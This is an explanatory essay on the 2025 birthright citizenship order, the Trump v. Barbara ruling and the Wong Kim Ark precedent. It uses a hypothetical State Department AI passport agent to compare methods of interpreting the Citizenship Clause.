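# The 2025 birthright citizenship order and how an AI agent issuing government documents should read the law

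## The order, the documents it covered and the question for an AI agent

Executive Order 14160, which President Donald Trump signed on January 20, 2025, directed federal agencies to stop issuing proof of citizenship to children born in the United States whose parents were in the country unlawfully or only temporarily. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* that the Constitution makes those children citizens, so the order could not stand. For the seventeen months between the order and the ruling, the President's instruction to the agencies contradicted the prevailing reading of the Constitution. The President's side had a case. Serious lawyers argued it, and four of the nine justices declined to join the majority's constitutional holding. If an AI system had been processing passports during those months, someone would have had to decide which reading it should apply,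 or the system would have applied one without anyone having made that decision.

Suppose a girl is born in Texas in April 2025 to a mother on a student visa and a father who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). Her parents apply for a passport for her, and an AI agent at the State Department receives the form and her Texas birth certificate. If the Constitution makes her a citizen, refusing the passport would deny her proof of her citizenship. If it doesn't, the agent would certify a citizenship she lacks and disobey the President by issuing one.

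This is close to a real case, apart from the agent. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2025), described a girl under the pseudonym "Sarah", born in Utah in April 2025. Her mother, a citizen of Taiwan, had lived in the United States for twelve years and was there on a student visa. Her father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The mother had applied for a passport for Sarah, whose three siblings are US citizens. Another child in the same lawsuit, "Matthew", was born in Florida in March 2025 to a mother without lawful status and already had his passport.

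### What the order covered

The dispute turns on a few words. The Citizenship Clause, the first sentence of the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1868, makes citizens of "persons born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Congress repeated the phrase about jurisdiction in the citizenship statute, 8 U.S.C. § 1401(a). Both sides accepted that the phrase leaves some people out, the children of foreign diplomats being the standard example. In the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Protecting the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2025), Trump declared that it also leaves out a child born in either of these situations:

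- The mother was unlawfully present in the United States, and the father was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident at the time of the birth.
- The mother's presence was lawful but temporary, for instance on a student, work or tourist visa or under the Visa Waiver Program, and the father was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident at the time of the birth.

The order excluded the Texas girl because her mother's stay was temporary. It would not have applied to her if either parent had held a green card. The order used "mother" and "father" to mean the biological parents, whom a birth certificate does not always identify.

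The operative part of the order barred federal departments and agencies from issuing documents that recognized the citizenship of such a child, and from accepting state or local government documents that purported to recognize it. The ban on accepting documents matters a good deal in practice, because a state birth certificate is the usual proof that someone was born in the country. Under guidance that NBC Palm Springs described in *Trump Administration Outlines Passport and Social Security Changes for Birthright Citizenship Order* (2025), a birth certificate alone would no longer have been enough to get a newborn a Social Security number.

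The ban extended to every federal agency, but the order gave particular duties to the Attorney General, the Commissioner of Social Security, and the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security. They were to bring their departments' rules into line with the order and make sure that no "officers, employees, or agents" acted inconsistently with it. The order covered only births more than 30 days after the signing, from February 20, 2025 onward, and it expressly exempted the children of lawful permanent residents.

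The Migration Policy Institute's *Repealing Birthright Citizenship Would Significantly Increase the Size of the U.S. Unauthorized Population* projects an average of 222,000 births a year, over the next fifty years, to immigrant parents who are unauthorized or on temporary visas. At that rate, roughly 300,000 children covered by the order would have been born between February 20, 2025 and the ruling. Including births to later generations raises the projection to 255,000 a year, because under the order a child born without citizenship could grow up to have children without it too.

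The State Department's implementation plan, *Executive Order 14160*, which never took effect, divides passport work into two stages. At acceptance, an agent checks that the application is complete, and under the plan this would have included original proof of a parent's citizenship or immigration status. At adjudication, the department decides whether the applicant is a citizen. An AI agent that handled only acceptance would just have had to ask for different documents, because the legal question arises at adjudication.

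### From the order to the ruling

Within weeks of the signing, judges in four federal district courts had blocked the order, three of them with universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone. On June 27, 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court limited such injunctions without deciding whether the order was lawful, and it postponed the ban on documents until July 27. On July 10, the New Hampshire court protected a nationwide class of affected children, including Sarah. The Supreme Court's docket for *Trump v. Barbara* (2025) shows that the justices took the case on December 5, 2025, heard argument on April 1, 2026, and ruled against the government on June 30.

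Trump signed a narrower order five weeks later. The White House published it as *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship* (2026), and the State Department's web page on *Executive Order 14160* lists it as superseding the original. The new order repeats the ban on issuing and accepting documents but applies it to smaller groups of children with no citizen parent, including the children of foreign government employees, of members of designated terrorist organizations and of parents who paid to arrange a birth on American soil. It would not cover the Texas girl unless one of her parents met such a condition. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the order on September 2, as the Associated Press reported in *A judge blocks Trump's new bid to curb birthright citizenship* (2026). A judge in Washington blocked it for a further class on November 25, according to ABC News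 in *Judge blocks latest Trump effort to restrict birthright citizenship* (2026). An agency could therefore again face a presidential instruction that conflicts with a judge's reading of the Constitution, but this time it would have a Supreme Court decision to go by.

### Why an AI agent needs an interpretive method

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks, here checking applications and issuing or refusing documents. The agent in the Texas example is hypothetical. The State Department plans for people to do this work. Under its guidance for the later order, *Executive Order 14418*, passport agency staff review the form, the parents' sworn statements and government records to assess whether the child is covered.

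The thought experiment is plausible, though. The State Department will pilot online applications for first-time passports, and people will reach them through America.gov, the federal government's AI chatbot, according to Dille (2026) in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*. Helping people apply is still far from deciding their applications. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, already has an AI agent that handles 100,000 conversations with travelers a month. The software company Salesforce says the agent resolves 96% of them without a human, according to Robles (2026) in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*. Answering a question about airport security is much easier than deciding who is a citizen, so we can infer little from that figure about how such an agent would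 handle passports. A remark from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, quoted by Will (2026) in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, is perhaps more relevant. If staff cuts make human review impractical in one department, it would be unwise to assume that a person will always check an agent's legal conclusions in another.

An interpretive method is a rule for deciding what a legal text means. In the Texas file, the agent confirms from the birth certificate that the girl was born in the United States, finds her mother's student visa and establishes that her father has no green card. It now has every fact that matters but still can't act, because it can't determine from those facts alone whether she was "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States when she was born. It also needs a legal premise about what that phrase means, and it needs an interpretive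 method to reach one.

The agency's programmers might supply the agent's reading of the law. If they write a rule that refuses a passport whenever neither parent is a citizen or permanent resident, they have adopted the President's reading, but their rule is broader than the order. By the government's own account, the order spares some children whom the rule would catch, such as those whose mothers have been granted asylum. If the programmers give the agent the department's manual instead, it will adopt the reading of whoever wrote the manual. If they give it no guidance, it will interpret legal texts however its training has disposed it to, using a method that nobody chose and that may be hard to describe. Passing the file to a supervisor helps, but the agent must first recognize that the file raises a legal question, and the applicant has no passport while the agent waits for an answer.

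An agent told simply to follow the order would still have to interpret it. The legal scholar Titshaw (2026) notes that the order's key terms, "unlawfully present" and presence that is "lawful but temporary", were unclear, and that the government defined them only six months after the signing. The definitions came from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles immigration applications. USCIS (2025) took its meaning of unlawful presence from a statute that, as it acknowledged, does not expressly apply to the order. It had no statute to use for "lawful but temporary", so it wrote its own definition, which covers a stay that is limited in time, requires reapplication or is otherwise "not perpetual".

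These choices affect real cases. Under the USCIS definition, a mother's presence is permanent enough for her child to be a citizen if she has been granted asylum, but not if she has withholding of removal, a related protection against deportation to a country where she would face persecution. The text of the order doesn't make this distinction.

The order's wording on fathers creates a different problem. It covers only fathers who are citizens or lawful permanent residents, but a man can be neither and still be a US national, as some people born in American Samoa are. Read literally, the order excludes his child if the mother is on a tourist visa. The State Department and USCIS both treated such a child as a citizen. Their reading is surely more sensible, but an agent that followed the order's exact words would have refused to issue the child documents.

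A clause near the end of the order also required agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". An agent could read this as boilerplate, or as permission, or even an instruction, to issue the passport if it concluded that the Constitution made the girl a citizen. Telling the agent to obey doesn't settle which reading is right.

### The candidate methods

Five methods are worth considering for the Texas file:

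- **Text and precedent.** The agent reads the words of the Clause together with the decisions that interpret them, chiefly *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), and on the long-prevailing understanding of that case it issues the passport.
- **Original meaning.** The agent follows originalism, the view that a constitutional text keeps the meaning it had for the public at its adoption, and looks for what "subject to the jurisdiction thereof" meant in the 1860s.
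- **The President's official reading.** The agent treats the order as the executive branch's settled view of the law and refuses.
- **Court orders alone.** The agent forms no view of the Constitution, and does as the agency instructs unless a judge has forbidden it in a case that covers this child.
- **Prediction.** The agent estimates what the courts will eventually hold and acts on the likeliest answer.

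Naming a method of interpretation does not always determine the result, and original meaning is the clearest example. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *Barbara*, relied heavily on history, from English common law to the congressional debates of 1866, and concluded that children like the Texas girl are citizens. Justice Clarence Thomas examined the same period but, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), took the original public meaning to exclude the children of foreign temporary visitors. An agency that told its agent only to be an originalist would therefore not have told it what to do with the passport.

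Methods that give the same answer about the girl can also differ on what would change it. An agent that follows precedent should reverse its answer when the Supreme Court reverses itself. One that defers to the President might change its answer after an election. One that looks only to court orders can change its answer after a ruling on the scope of injunctions, even if no court has said anything new about citizenship.

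The birthright order is a good case for comparing these methods. A mistake would harm identifiable children. "Barbara," the Honduran mother after whom the case is named, was expecting a baby in October 2025 and planned to apply for food assistance and Medicaid for the child. On the Texas facts, one reading would have the agent issue the girl's passport and another would have it refuse, with no compromise possible. The Supreme Court also later gave an authoritative answer, which is rare for hypothetical questions about how an AI system should behave.

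Given that answer, a refusal in 2025 would have denied a citizen her passport. But a method that led to a passport was not necessarily a good one, since an agent that approved every application without reading it would also have got the Texas file right. It is fairer to compare what each method would have recommended on the law as it stood in 2025, before anyone knew how the justices would vote.

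## The reading from text and precedent

Suppose the State Department had told its agent, when Trump signed the order, to follow the constitutional text and the Supreme Court decisions that interpret it. The agent's short reading list would have included the Citizenship Clause, an 1812 decision about a warship, an 1884 decision about a man born into an Indian tribe, and, most importantly, *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* (1898), in which the Court held that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen. The agent could have used these to build a fairly complete argument that the Texas girl is a citizen too. The argument's one weakness is that Wong's parents had made their permanent home in California, whereas the girl's mother was in the country on a student visa.

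### The word "jurisdiction"

In ordinary legal usage, a government's jurisdiction is its power to govern. The Supreme Court majority in *Barbara* cited dictionaries of the period for this meaning. Webster's 1865 dictionary defined jurisdiction as the "power of governing or legislating", and Joseph Worcester's 1860 dictionary defined "subject to" as living under someone's dominion. The girl easily qualifies under those definitions, because American law applied to her and her parents from her birth.

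Dictionaries rarely settle the meaning of a legal term, and lawyers of the 1860s had a better source in *Schooner Exchange v. McFaddon* (1812). In that case, Chief Justice John Marshall explained why American courts had no power over a foreign sovereign's warship in an American port. He started from the premise that a nation's jurisdiction within its own territory is "exclusive and absolute", so any exception must come from the nation's own consent. He reasoned that a nation implicitly consents to exempt visiting sovereigns, their ministers, their warships, and any foreign troops it allows to cross its territory. Ministers had to be exempt, he argued, because no ruler would send one abroad if that put the minister under another ruler's command.

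Marshall saw no such reason to exempt private people who travel for "business or caprice". He reasoned that exempting them from local law would endanger the public, and that their own government had no motive to want the exemption because they were not on its business. An ordinary foreign student is a private visitor in this sense.

Marshall was not writing about citizenship, so the agent would need a reason to apply his meaning to the Clause. Justice Horace Gray gave one in *Wong Kim Ark*, presuming that Congress and the states had used "jurisdiction" as Marshall had. He found the same usage in naturalization acts going back to 1790, which treated foreigners living in the country as "under the jurisdiction of the United States" before they had taken any oath to it. He also found it at the end of the same section of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny equal protection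 to any person "within its jurisdiction". The Court had already held in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that Chinese subjects living in San Francisco could claim that protection, and Gray thought it impossible for someone to be within California's jurisdiction but outside that of the United States.

*Elk v. Wilkins* (1884) is awkward for this reading. It concerned a man who was born into an Indian tribe but had left it and lived among white citizens. The justices held that he was not a citizen, although he was born on American soil. They wrote that the Clause requires a person to be "completely subject" to the political jurisdiction of the United States, not merely subject in some respect. Taken alone, that language might exclude the Texas girl if she acquired a foreign nationality from her parents at birth.

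An agent that kept reading would find that Gray confined *Elk* to members of the tribes, which American law treated as alien nations inside the country, and said it had no bearing on the children of foreign parents who were not diplomats. The *Barbara* majority explained further that by treating the tribes as governments with their own dominions, the United States had given up part of its jurisdiction over them, much as it does with an ambassador.

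The exception for children of tribal members is perhaps the least satisfying part of the argument. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained in *Barbara* that the families' lawyers could not convincingly explain why the Constitution would exclude these children but include the children of people in the country unlawfully. Congress made American Indians citizens by statute in 1924, so the distinction now has little practical effect on them. An agent following precedent doesn't have to find the distinction satisfying, because Gray drew it in the controlling case.

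### The birthplace rule and *Dred Scott*

Most of Gray's argument was historical. The Constitution does not say who is a citizen by birth, so he turned to the common law, the judge-made English law that the colonies inherited. In *Calvin's Case* (1608), English judges decided that a child born in Scotland could hold land in England. Sir Edward Coke, one of the judges, described a two-way tie in which the ruler owes protection and the subject owes allegiance. A child born under the king's protection owed him allegiance from birth and was therefore his subject, however "momentary and uncertain" the stay. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the standard account of English law, described the same exchange in 1765. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Barbara* that a foreign mother could arrive, give birth and leave the next day, and her child would remain a British subject.

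The exceptions follow from the same reasoning. The king could not protect a child born in a fort that his enemies held, or in lands such as Normandy that he claimed but did not rule, so that child owed him nothing. The law treated an ambassador's family as if it had never left home. But it made no difference whether the king wanted the parents in his realm. English law ordered the Romani people to leave on pain of imprisonment or death, yet their children born in England were still natural-born subjects. That example is useful for a child like Matthew, whose mother had no lawful status. Gray did not discuss large-scale illegal immigration, which, as Kavanaugh noted, was mostly unknown in 1868.

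American courts kept the rule after independence. The best-known case is *Lynch v. Clarke* (1844), a New York inheritance dispute. Julia Lynch wanted her late uncle's land, and state law barred aliens from inheriting it. She was born in the United States and later returned from Ireland. The judge, Assistant Vice Chancellor Sandford, held that her birth in the United States made her a citizen, and wrote that the rule covered the children of foreigners on a "temporary sojourn".

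*Lynch* matters to the agent because others relied on it, including President Lincoln's attorney general, Edward Bates, in 1862 and Gray in 1898. Justice Thomas argued in his *Barbara* dissent that the majority gave *Lynch* far too much weight. He noted that Sandford sat in what amounted to a trial court, that the legislature replaced the statute he was interpreting within a year, and that the state soon abolished his court. Those are fair points about the ruling's authority, and an 1844 state trial ruling would not bind a federal agency in any case.

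*Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) broke with the birthplace rule. Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that Black Americans descended from slaves were born in the country and owed allegiance to its government, which would have made them citizens at common law. But he held that because of their ancestry they were not citizens and could not become citizens. Attorney General Edward Bates rejected Taney's premise in an official opinion five years later, treating every person born in the country as presumptively a citizen. Congress wrote a birthright rule into the Civil Rights Act of 1866, but opponents objected that a statute could not override a constitutional ruling. The Fourteenth Amendment met that objection by putting the rule in the Constitution.

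According to Gray, the Clause restored the old rule, guaranteed that it covered Black Americans and prevented Congress from changing it. The senator who introduced the Clause said it declared existing law, though the order's defenders rely on other remarks from the 1866 debates.

At first the executive branch read the Clause the same way. In 1872 Attorney General George Williams considered a child born in New York City to Austrian parents who were only "temporarily residing" there, and concluded that the child was an American. Those facts match the Texas girl's very closely. But an attorney general's opinion is not a judicial precedent, and by 1885 the State Department was refusing to recognize some children in this position as citizens.

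### What the justices decided in *Wong Kim Ark*

Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco in 1873. His parents were subjects of the Emperor of China who lived and did business in the city until they went back to China in 1890. Wong worked as a laborer in California. He visited China in 1890, and officials let him return as a native-born citizen. In August 1895 he came back from a second visit, and the customs collector refused to let him land, on the sole ground that he was not a citizen. The Chinese Exclusion Acts barred Chinese laborers from entering, but the government conceded that they could not bar a citizen. The collector was in much the same position as the Texas agent, because the dispute was over the meaning of a phrase and not over the facts.

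A federal district court ordered Wong's release, and the government appealed. Its lawyers conceded that attorneys general, federal and state courts and, until 1885, the State Department had all agreed that birth in the United States conferred citizenship. They argued that all of these authorities had been mistaken.

According to a Just Security analysis of the case, both sides accepted that the Clause largely codified the earlier law of citizenship while securing it for Black Americans, but they disagreed about what that law was. Solicitor General Holmes Conrad argued that the United States had never adopted the English birthplace rule. The government's lawyers contended that international law had replaced it with a rule under which children take their parents' nationality, which would make Wong Chinese, like his parents.

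Gray rejected this in an opinion for six of the eight justices who took part. He found no settled international rule in the 1860s that could have displaced the birthplace rule. Germany and Switzerland denied citizenship to the native-born children of foreigners, but Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands appeared to grant it, and several other countries granted it with conditions. American statutes that gave citizenship to the foreign-born children of Americans had added to the birthplace rule without replacing it. He also pointed out that the government's theory would take citizenship from thousands of people of English, Irish and German parentage who had always been treated as Americans.

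He concluded that the Clause affirms the "ancient and fundamental rule of citizenship by birth within the territory", with exceptions for these children:

- Children of foreign sovereigns or their ministers.
- Children born on foreign public ships.
- Children of enemies, born during a hostile occupation of American territory.
- Children of members of Indian tribes who owed direct allegiance to their tribes.

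Gray called the last of these the "single additional exception" to a list as old as the rule itself. This wording implies a complete list, not a set of examples that courts could add to. Kavanaugh, who voted against the order because of the citizenship statute, thought Gray was wrong to close the list. He would let courts recognize new exceptions for new circumstances that resemble the old ones, just as they apply the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches to cars. But he agreed that Gray had closed it, and that readers of the decision had consistently understood it that way. Six of the nine justices in 2026 therefore read *Wong Kim Ark* as leaving no room for the two exceptions the order tried to add.

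Chief Justice Melville Fuller dissented, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan. Fuller regarded the birthplace rule as a feudal relic that had bound people to the king for life, and he thought Americans had rejected it in the Revolution. In his view, a person was completely subject to American jurisdiction only if they were in no way subject to another government's political jurisdiction. Wong's parents were still the Emperor's subjects, and neither American law nor the treaties with China allowed them to become Americans, so Fuller concluded that their son was not a citizen either.

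Fuller also complained that the English rule made no exception for births during a "mere temporary or accidental sojourn". He found it unreasonable that a child born to foreigners passing through the country should be eligible for the presidency. These objections would have little force against a rule limited to settled immigrants, so they are some evidence that the majority's rule was broader. They are not conclusive, because dissenting judges sometimes exaggerate what the majority has done. According to Tyler's *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship* (2026), Harlan later said in a speech that he regretted his vote.

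### The parents' domicile, and what counts as a holding

Gray's opinion repeatedly mentions the domicile, or permanent home, of Wong's parents, which is a problem for the Texas girl. The question he posed at the start was about a child whose parents had "a permanent domicil and residence in the United States", and at the end he repeated it and answered yes. Near the end he also wrote that the Amendment includes the children of all other persons "domiciled within the United States". Thomas found seven such references in Gray's first paragraph. Six years before the order, *The Significance of "Domicile" in Wong Kim Ark* (Eastman, 2019) took up the argument that domicile limits the decision. If that argument is right, the decision protects only the children of settled immigrants, and the girl needs some other authority.

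Whether it is right depends on the difference between a holding and a dictum. The holding is the rule the judges needed to decide the case, and it binds lower courts in later cases. A dictum is a remark that goes further than the case required, and it can persuade but doesn't bind. Marshall justified the distinction in *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821) on the ground that judges carefully examine the question before them but seldom work out how their other remarks would apply elsewhere.

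Nobody in *Wong Kim Ark* represented a temporary visitor's child. Thomas therefore called Gray's broader statements dicta and found the order fully consistent with the decision. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting separately, also read the holding much more narrowly than the majority did. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in another dissent that a rule based on the parents' permanent home was consistent with that holding.

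Gray had relied on Marshall's maxim himself. In the *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), Justice Samuel Miller had remarked that the Clause was meant to exclude the children of "citizens or subjects of foreign States". If that remark had been binding, Wong would have lost. But *Slaughter-House* concerned a slaughterhouse monopoly in New Orleans, so Gray quoted Marshall and set the remark aside. He added that Miller had grouped consuls with ministers, although consuls do not normally have diplomatic immunity, which suggested that Miller had not chosen his words with much care.

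Thomas quoted the same maxim against Gray. The two cases are not alike, however. Miller's remark could disappear from the *Slaughter-House* opinion without affecting the decision about the monopoly. Gray's account of the birthplace rule is how he got from Wong's birth to Wong's citizenship:

1. The Clause adopted the common-law rule.
2. Under that rule, a child born in a country's territory and under its power is a citizen, whoever the parents are, unless an exception applies.
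3. Wong was born in San Francisco, under the power of the United States, and no exception applied.
4. Wong was therefore a citizen.

This argument does not depend on domicile. Adding a domicile requirement would mean rewriting the second step, and much of Gray's evidence would then contradict it. For instance, he quoted Lord Chief Justice Cockburn as saying that it made no difference under English law whether the parents had settled or were "merely temporarily sojourning". The *Barbara* majority made essentially this point when it replied that the reasoning behind the holding is incompatible with a domicile requirement. Roberts added that Gray had reviewed the history exhaustively without identifying any evidence that the ratifiers thought they were imposing one.

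The agent can't avoid the problem by treating every fact in Gray's question as a limit on the holding. The question also specifies that the parents were of Chinese descent, were carrying on business and did not work for the Emperor as diplomats, and nobody thinks a child's citizenship depends on whether her parents ran a business. To find out which facts matter, a reader has to look at the reason for the decision, which lawyers call its *ratio decidendi*. Gray's reasoning explains why diplomatic work matters but gives domicile no similar role. The day before the justices heard argument, Mikhail (2026) called the government's claim that jurisdiction depends on domicile "novel" in *Jurisdiction, Domicile, and the Ratio Decidendi of Wong Kim Ark*.

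Gray's sentence about persons "domiciled within the United States" is harder to explain away, because he was stating a conclusion there as well as describing Wong's family. He most likely meant that domicile was enough, not that it was necessary. He immediately added that a foreign resident's allegiance is "local and temporary" and lasts only while that person stays in the country, which is equally true of a visitor. He then quoted Daniel Webster, a former secretary of state, as saying that foreigners owe obedience to local law "independently of any domiciliation", though Webster was discussing liability for treason and other crimes, not the citizenship of children. A commentary in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, described the decision as open to conflicting readings. The wording does seem to allow them, but the broader reading fits Gray's reasoning much better.

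Even an agent that accepted the narrow construction would have had trouble justifying a refusal. If *Wong Kim Ark* covers only settled immigrants, it leaves the status of visitors' children undecided rather than excluding them from citizenship. The order also draws its lines by immigration status, which is not the same as domicile. The government likened Wong's parents to today's green card holders, a comparison that Just Security called legally and historically mistaken. Whether Sarah's mother had made the country her permanent home after twelve years there depends on her life and intentions, which the order does not take into account. People who enter unlawfully can also settle permanently. According to another Just Security analysis, the Justice Department had offered virtually nothing to support its position on their children, the larger of the order's two groups.

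### How the *Barbara* majority used the same materials

An agent would start from *Wong Kim Ark* because it has no authority to depart from it. The Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, so Roberts had more reason to show that the rule was correct as well as established. He began with the common law and *Dred Scott*, argued separately that the ordinary meaning of "jurisdiction" gives the same result, and then cited *Wong Kim Ark* as confirmation. His conclusion could therefore hold even if Gray's statements about visitors were dicta.

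Roberts also applied Marshall's reasoning directly to the children, which an agent in January 2025 would have had to do for itself. A country exempts diplomats' families because governing them would offend a foreign sovereign. No foreign sovereign has a motive to want that exemption for the children of private people, whether or not their parents had permission to come.

He also argued from the wording. The order repeatedly uses the words "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary", none of which appears in the Clause. The Clause mentions residence only to determine which state a citizen belongs to. If its drafters had thought that national citizenship depended on having a home in the country, it is odd that they required residence for state citizenship but not for national citizenship.

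The disagreement was narrower than it first appears. Roberts noted that the government and Thomas both accepted that the Clause incorporates common-law principles and that citizenship depends on allegiance. They disagreed with the majority about whether birth under American protection creates enough allegiance or a child needs a stronger kind that comes with domicile.

### What the method asks of an agent

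For a passport file, following text and precedent comes down to four instructions:

1. Find the controlling Supreme Court decision on the words at issue.
2. Take the rule from the decision's reasoning as well as its facts.
3. Check whether the applicant falls within one of the exceptions.
4. Check whether the Court has since overruled or narrowed the decision. If it has not, apply it, even if it looks wrong.

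In the Texas file, the agent would confirm that neither parent had diplomatic immunity, rule out the other exceptions and issue the passport. No later decision had narrowed *Wong Kim Ark*. The *Barbara* majority cited cases from 1957 and 1985 in which the justices had understood the rule broadly, although neither case required them to decide a child's citizenship. In 1943, as Tyler notes, the justices declined to revisit *Wong Kim Ark* when they refused to hear a challenge to the citizenship of Japanese Americans, whom the government was then imprisoning en masse. That refusal was not a ruling on the merits, but it left the precedent in place.

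The last instruction is the most important. A lower-court judge who thinks the Supreme Court made a mistake is expected to say so and apply the decision anyway, and a passport agent has no better claim to overrule it. Whether the President has a better claim is a separate question.

The method has advantages for an agency. The agent doesn't have to decide which historians are right about the 1860s, a question that divided the justices even after extensive briefing. A reviewer can check each step against a published opinion. The agent also needs to know only where the person was born and whether an exception applies. A domicile test would require far more facts. Tyler points out that courts sometimes need lengthy trials to establish where a person is domiciled, and that more than 3.5 million babies are born in the United States each year.

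The second instruction is the method's weak point. Two agents that follow precedent could disagree about the Texas girl if one tended to confine decisions to their facts. The broader reading of *Wong Kim Ark* is considerably stronger, so a careful agent should get this file right, but other precedents will be less clear. When a case falls outside what the courts have decided, precedent alone doesn't supply an answer, and the agent needs a second method.

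A precedent can also be clear and wrong. In 1860, the same agent would have refused a passport to a free Black man born in Massachusetts whose ancestors were slaves, because under *Dred Scott* he was not a citizen. It would have gone on refusing people like him until the Fourteenth Amendment changed the law, eleven years after the decision. Bates contradicted Taney's premise in 1862, while *Dred Scott* still stood, and few people today would say that he should have deferred.

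An exception that let an agent depart from a precedent it judged to be badly mistaken would have helped the applicant in 1860, but the Texas girl would have been denied her passport in 2025 if the order's defenders had persuaded the agent. They thought the prevailing understanding of *Wong Kim Ark* was badly mistaken, and Thomas presented his dissent as a defense of what the Amendment had promised to freed slaves. An agency could allow departures only in favor of recognizing someone's citizenship, which would give the right result for both applicants. But the agency would have to defend that as a policy about which mistakes are worse, because it doesn't follow from the method of following precedent.

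## The revisionist originalist reading and the replies to it

The order's defenders argued that it restored the original meaning of the Citizenship Clause. On their revisionist reading, the Clause excludes some or all children of parents present unlawfully or temporarily. This reading has two versions. Under the domicile theory, a child born in the United States is a citizen only if her parents have their permanent home there. The government argued this theory in the Supreme Court, and Justice Thomas adopted it in a dissent that Justice Gorsuch joined. Under the sole-allegiance theory, which Justice Alito set out in a separate dissent, the child must owe allegiance to no other country at birth.

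Under either theory, the Texas girl would probably not get her passport. But the two theories differ on which other children are citizens, and neither excludes exactly the same children as the order. An agency that wanted its agent to follow the revisionist reading would first have to specify which version.

### The domicile theory

Thomas began by saying that Americans regarded their fellow citizens as people who were born in the country and called it home. He used domicile to determine whether someone called the country home. Nineteenth-century authorities usually defined domicile as residence in a place with the intent to remain there permanently. Everyone had exactly one domicile, and a newborn took her parents'. A baby born in New York to a couple visiting from Vienna would therefore have been domiciled in Vienna.

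State citizenship worked this way and still does. A child born to New Yorkers on vacation in Florida is a citizen of New York. Thomas thought that, for the same reason, a child born to Canadians vacationing there should not be a citizen of the United States.

He then connected domicile to the words "subject to the jurisdiction". He accepted that visitors must obey local law, but he argued that a government's authority went much further over people who were domiciled in its territory:

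- Its law governed their personal affairs, such as marriage, divorce and inheritance.
- It could regulate their conduct even when they were abroad.
- It could tax them personally, and not just the property they had in its territory.
- It owed them protection when they traveled, and they owed it their primary allegiance in return.

Courts sometimes used the Clause's own phrase for this fuller relationship. In *Mandeville v. Huston* (1860), a Louisiana court described a party as "subject to the jurisdiction" of the place where he had made his usual home. This is a real textual argument, and it shows that the phrase had more than one legal use in the 1860s.

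The theory also fits Dred Scott, the case that the Amendment overruled. Scott's lawyers argued that he needed only a domicile in Missouri to sue as a citizen. Two years after he lost, Representative John Bingham, who later helped draft the Amendment, said that free persons "born and domiciled" in the United States were citizens from birth. Freed slaves had no other home, so a domicile test would have covered them whatever their race. Because a person can have only one domicile, the test would also have limited dual citizenship, which many Americans then thought dangerous. A congressional report of 1868 warned that dual nationals might have to fight for governments with which they had no connection.

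Thomas offered domicile as a single explanation for exceptions that he thought the majority could not connect. Roberts excluded diplomats' children because the United States gives up some of its authority over diplomats. But Thomas pointed out that many foreign officials have only partial immunity, much as American judges and police officers do. He also asked why the Cherokee Nation should count as more foreign than China. On his theory, temporary visitors belonged somewhere else, just as diplomats, invading soldiers and members of the tribes did.

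The majority replied that Thomas had answered the wrong question. Citizenship under the Clause depends on whether a traveler is subject to the jurisdiction of the country she is in, though she may well be subject to her home government's jurisdiction too. Roberts thought that she plainly was subject to the jurisdiction of the country she was in, based on Marshall's account in *Schooner Exchange*. He also objected that domicile differs from nationality, because an immigrant who settles in a new country does not become its citizen without naturalization and does not automatically lose the old citizenship.

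One of Thomas's own examples illustrates the problem. In 1853 Secretary of State William Marcy claimed the right to protect Martin Koszta against Austria. Koszta had settled in the United States but had not been naturalized. Marcy's letter shows that domicile mattered a great deal in international disputes, but also that a person could have an American domicile without formally being a citizen.

Roberts also objected that nobody seems to have noticed Americans starting to require the stronger allegiance that comes with domicile. The government dated this change at various points to the late eighteenth century, the early nineteenth century and Reconstruction, and Thomas gave no date. Roberts found no source from 1776 to 1868 that defined allegiance at birth by domicile.

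Thomas listed several authorities in response. A Massachusetts decision of 1839 stated that domicile "fixes" a person's allegiance, though the words he quoted are not about newborns. In *Ludlam v. Ludlam* (1860), a New York appeals court treated the children of people traveling abroad as an exception to the birthplace rule. Roberts called *Ludlam* the closest the dissent came, but noted that New York's highest court relied on *Lynch v. Clarke* instead when it decided the case. Thomas quoted a passage from that court's opinion saying that, by the law of nature, children follow the condition of their fathers.

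Both sides also claimed support from Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1834 that a "reasonable qualification" of the birthplace rule would exclude the children of people passing through. Thomas read this as a statement of the law, while Roberts read it as a suggestion for changing the law, which seems the more natural reading of "reasonable".

### The sole-allegiance theory

Alito built his argument on the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which granted citizenship to people born in the country who were "not subject to any foreign power", except for "Indians not taxed". The same Congress debated the Act and the Fourteenth Amendment within six months. It wanted the Amendment partly to protect the Act from a constitutional challenge, and Congress re-enacted the Act in 1870. Alito inferred that the Act and the Clause set the same test for citizenship, and that the Act's wording therefore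 explains the vaguer wording of the Clause.

Alito then asked why Congress had written "subject to any foreign power" if it meant only to exclude diplomats' children, whom it could easily have named. Instead, Congress described a characteristic they shared, and courts normally apply a general rule to everyone it describes, including people the legislators never thought about. He concluded that the Clause requires jurisdiction not limited by any foreign country's power. Members of the tribes failed this test because they had to obey tribal law, even though Congress could also regulate them.

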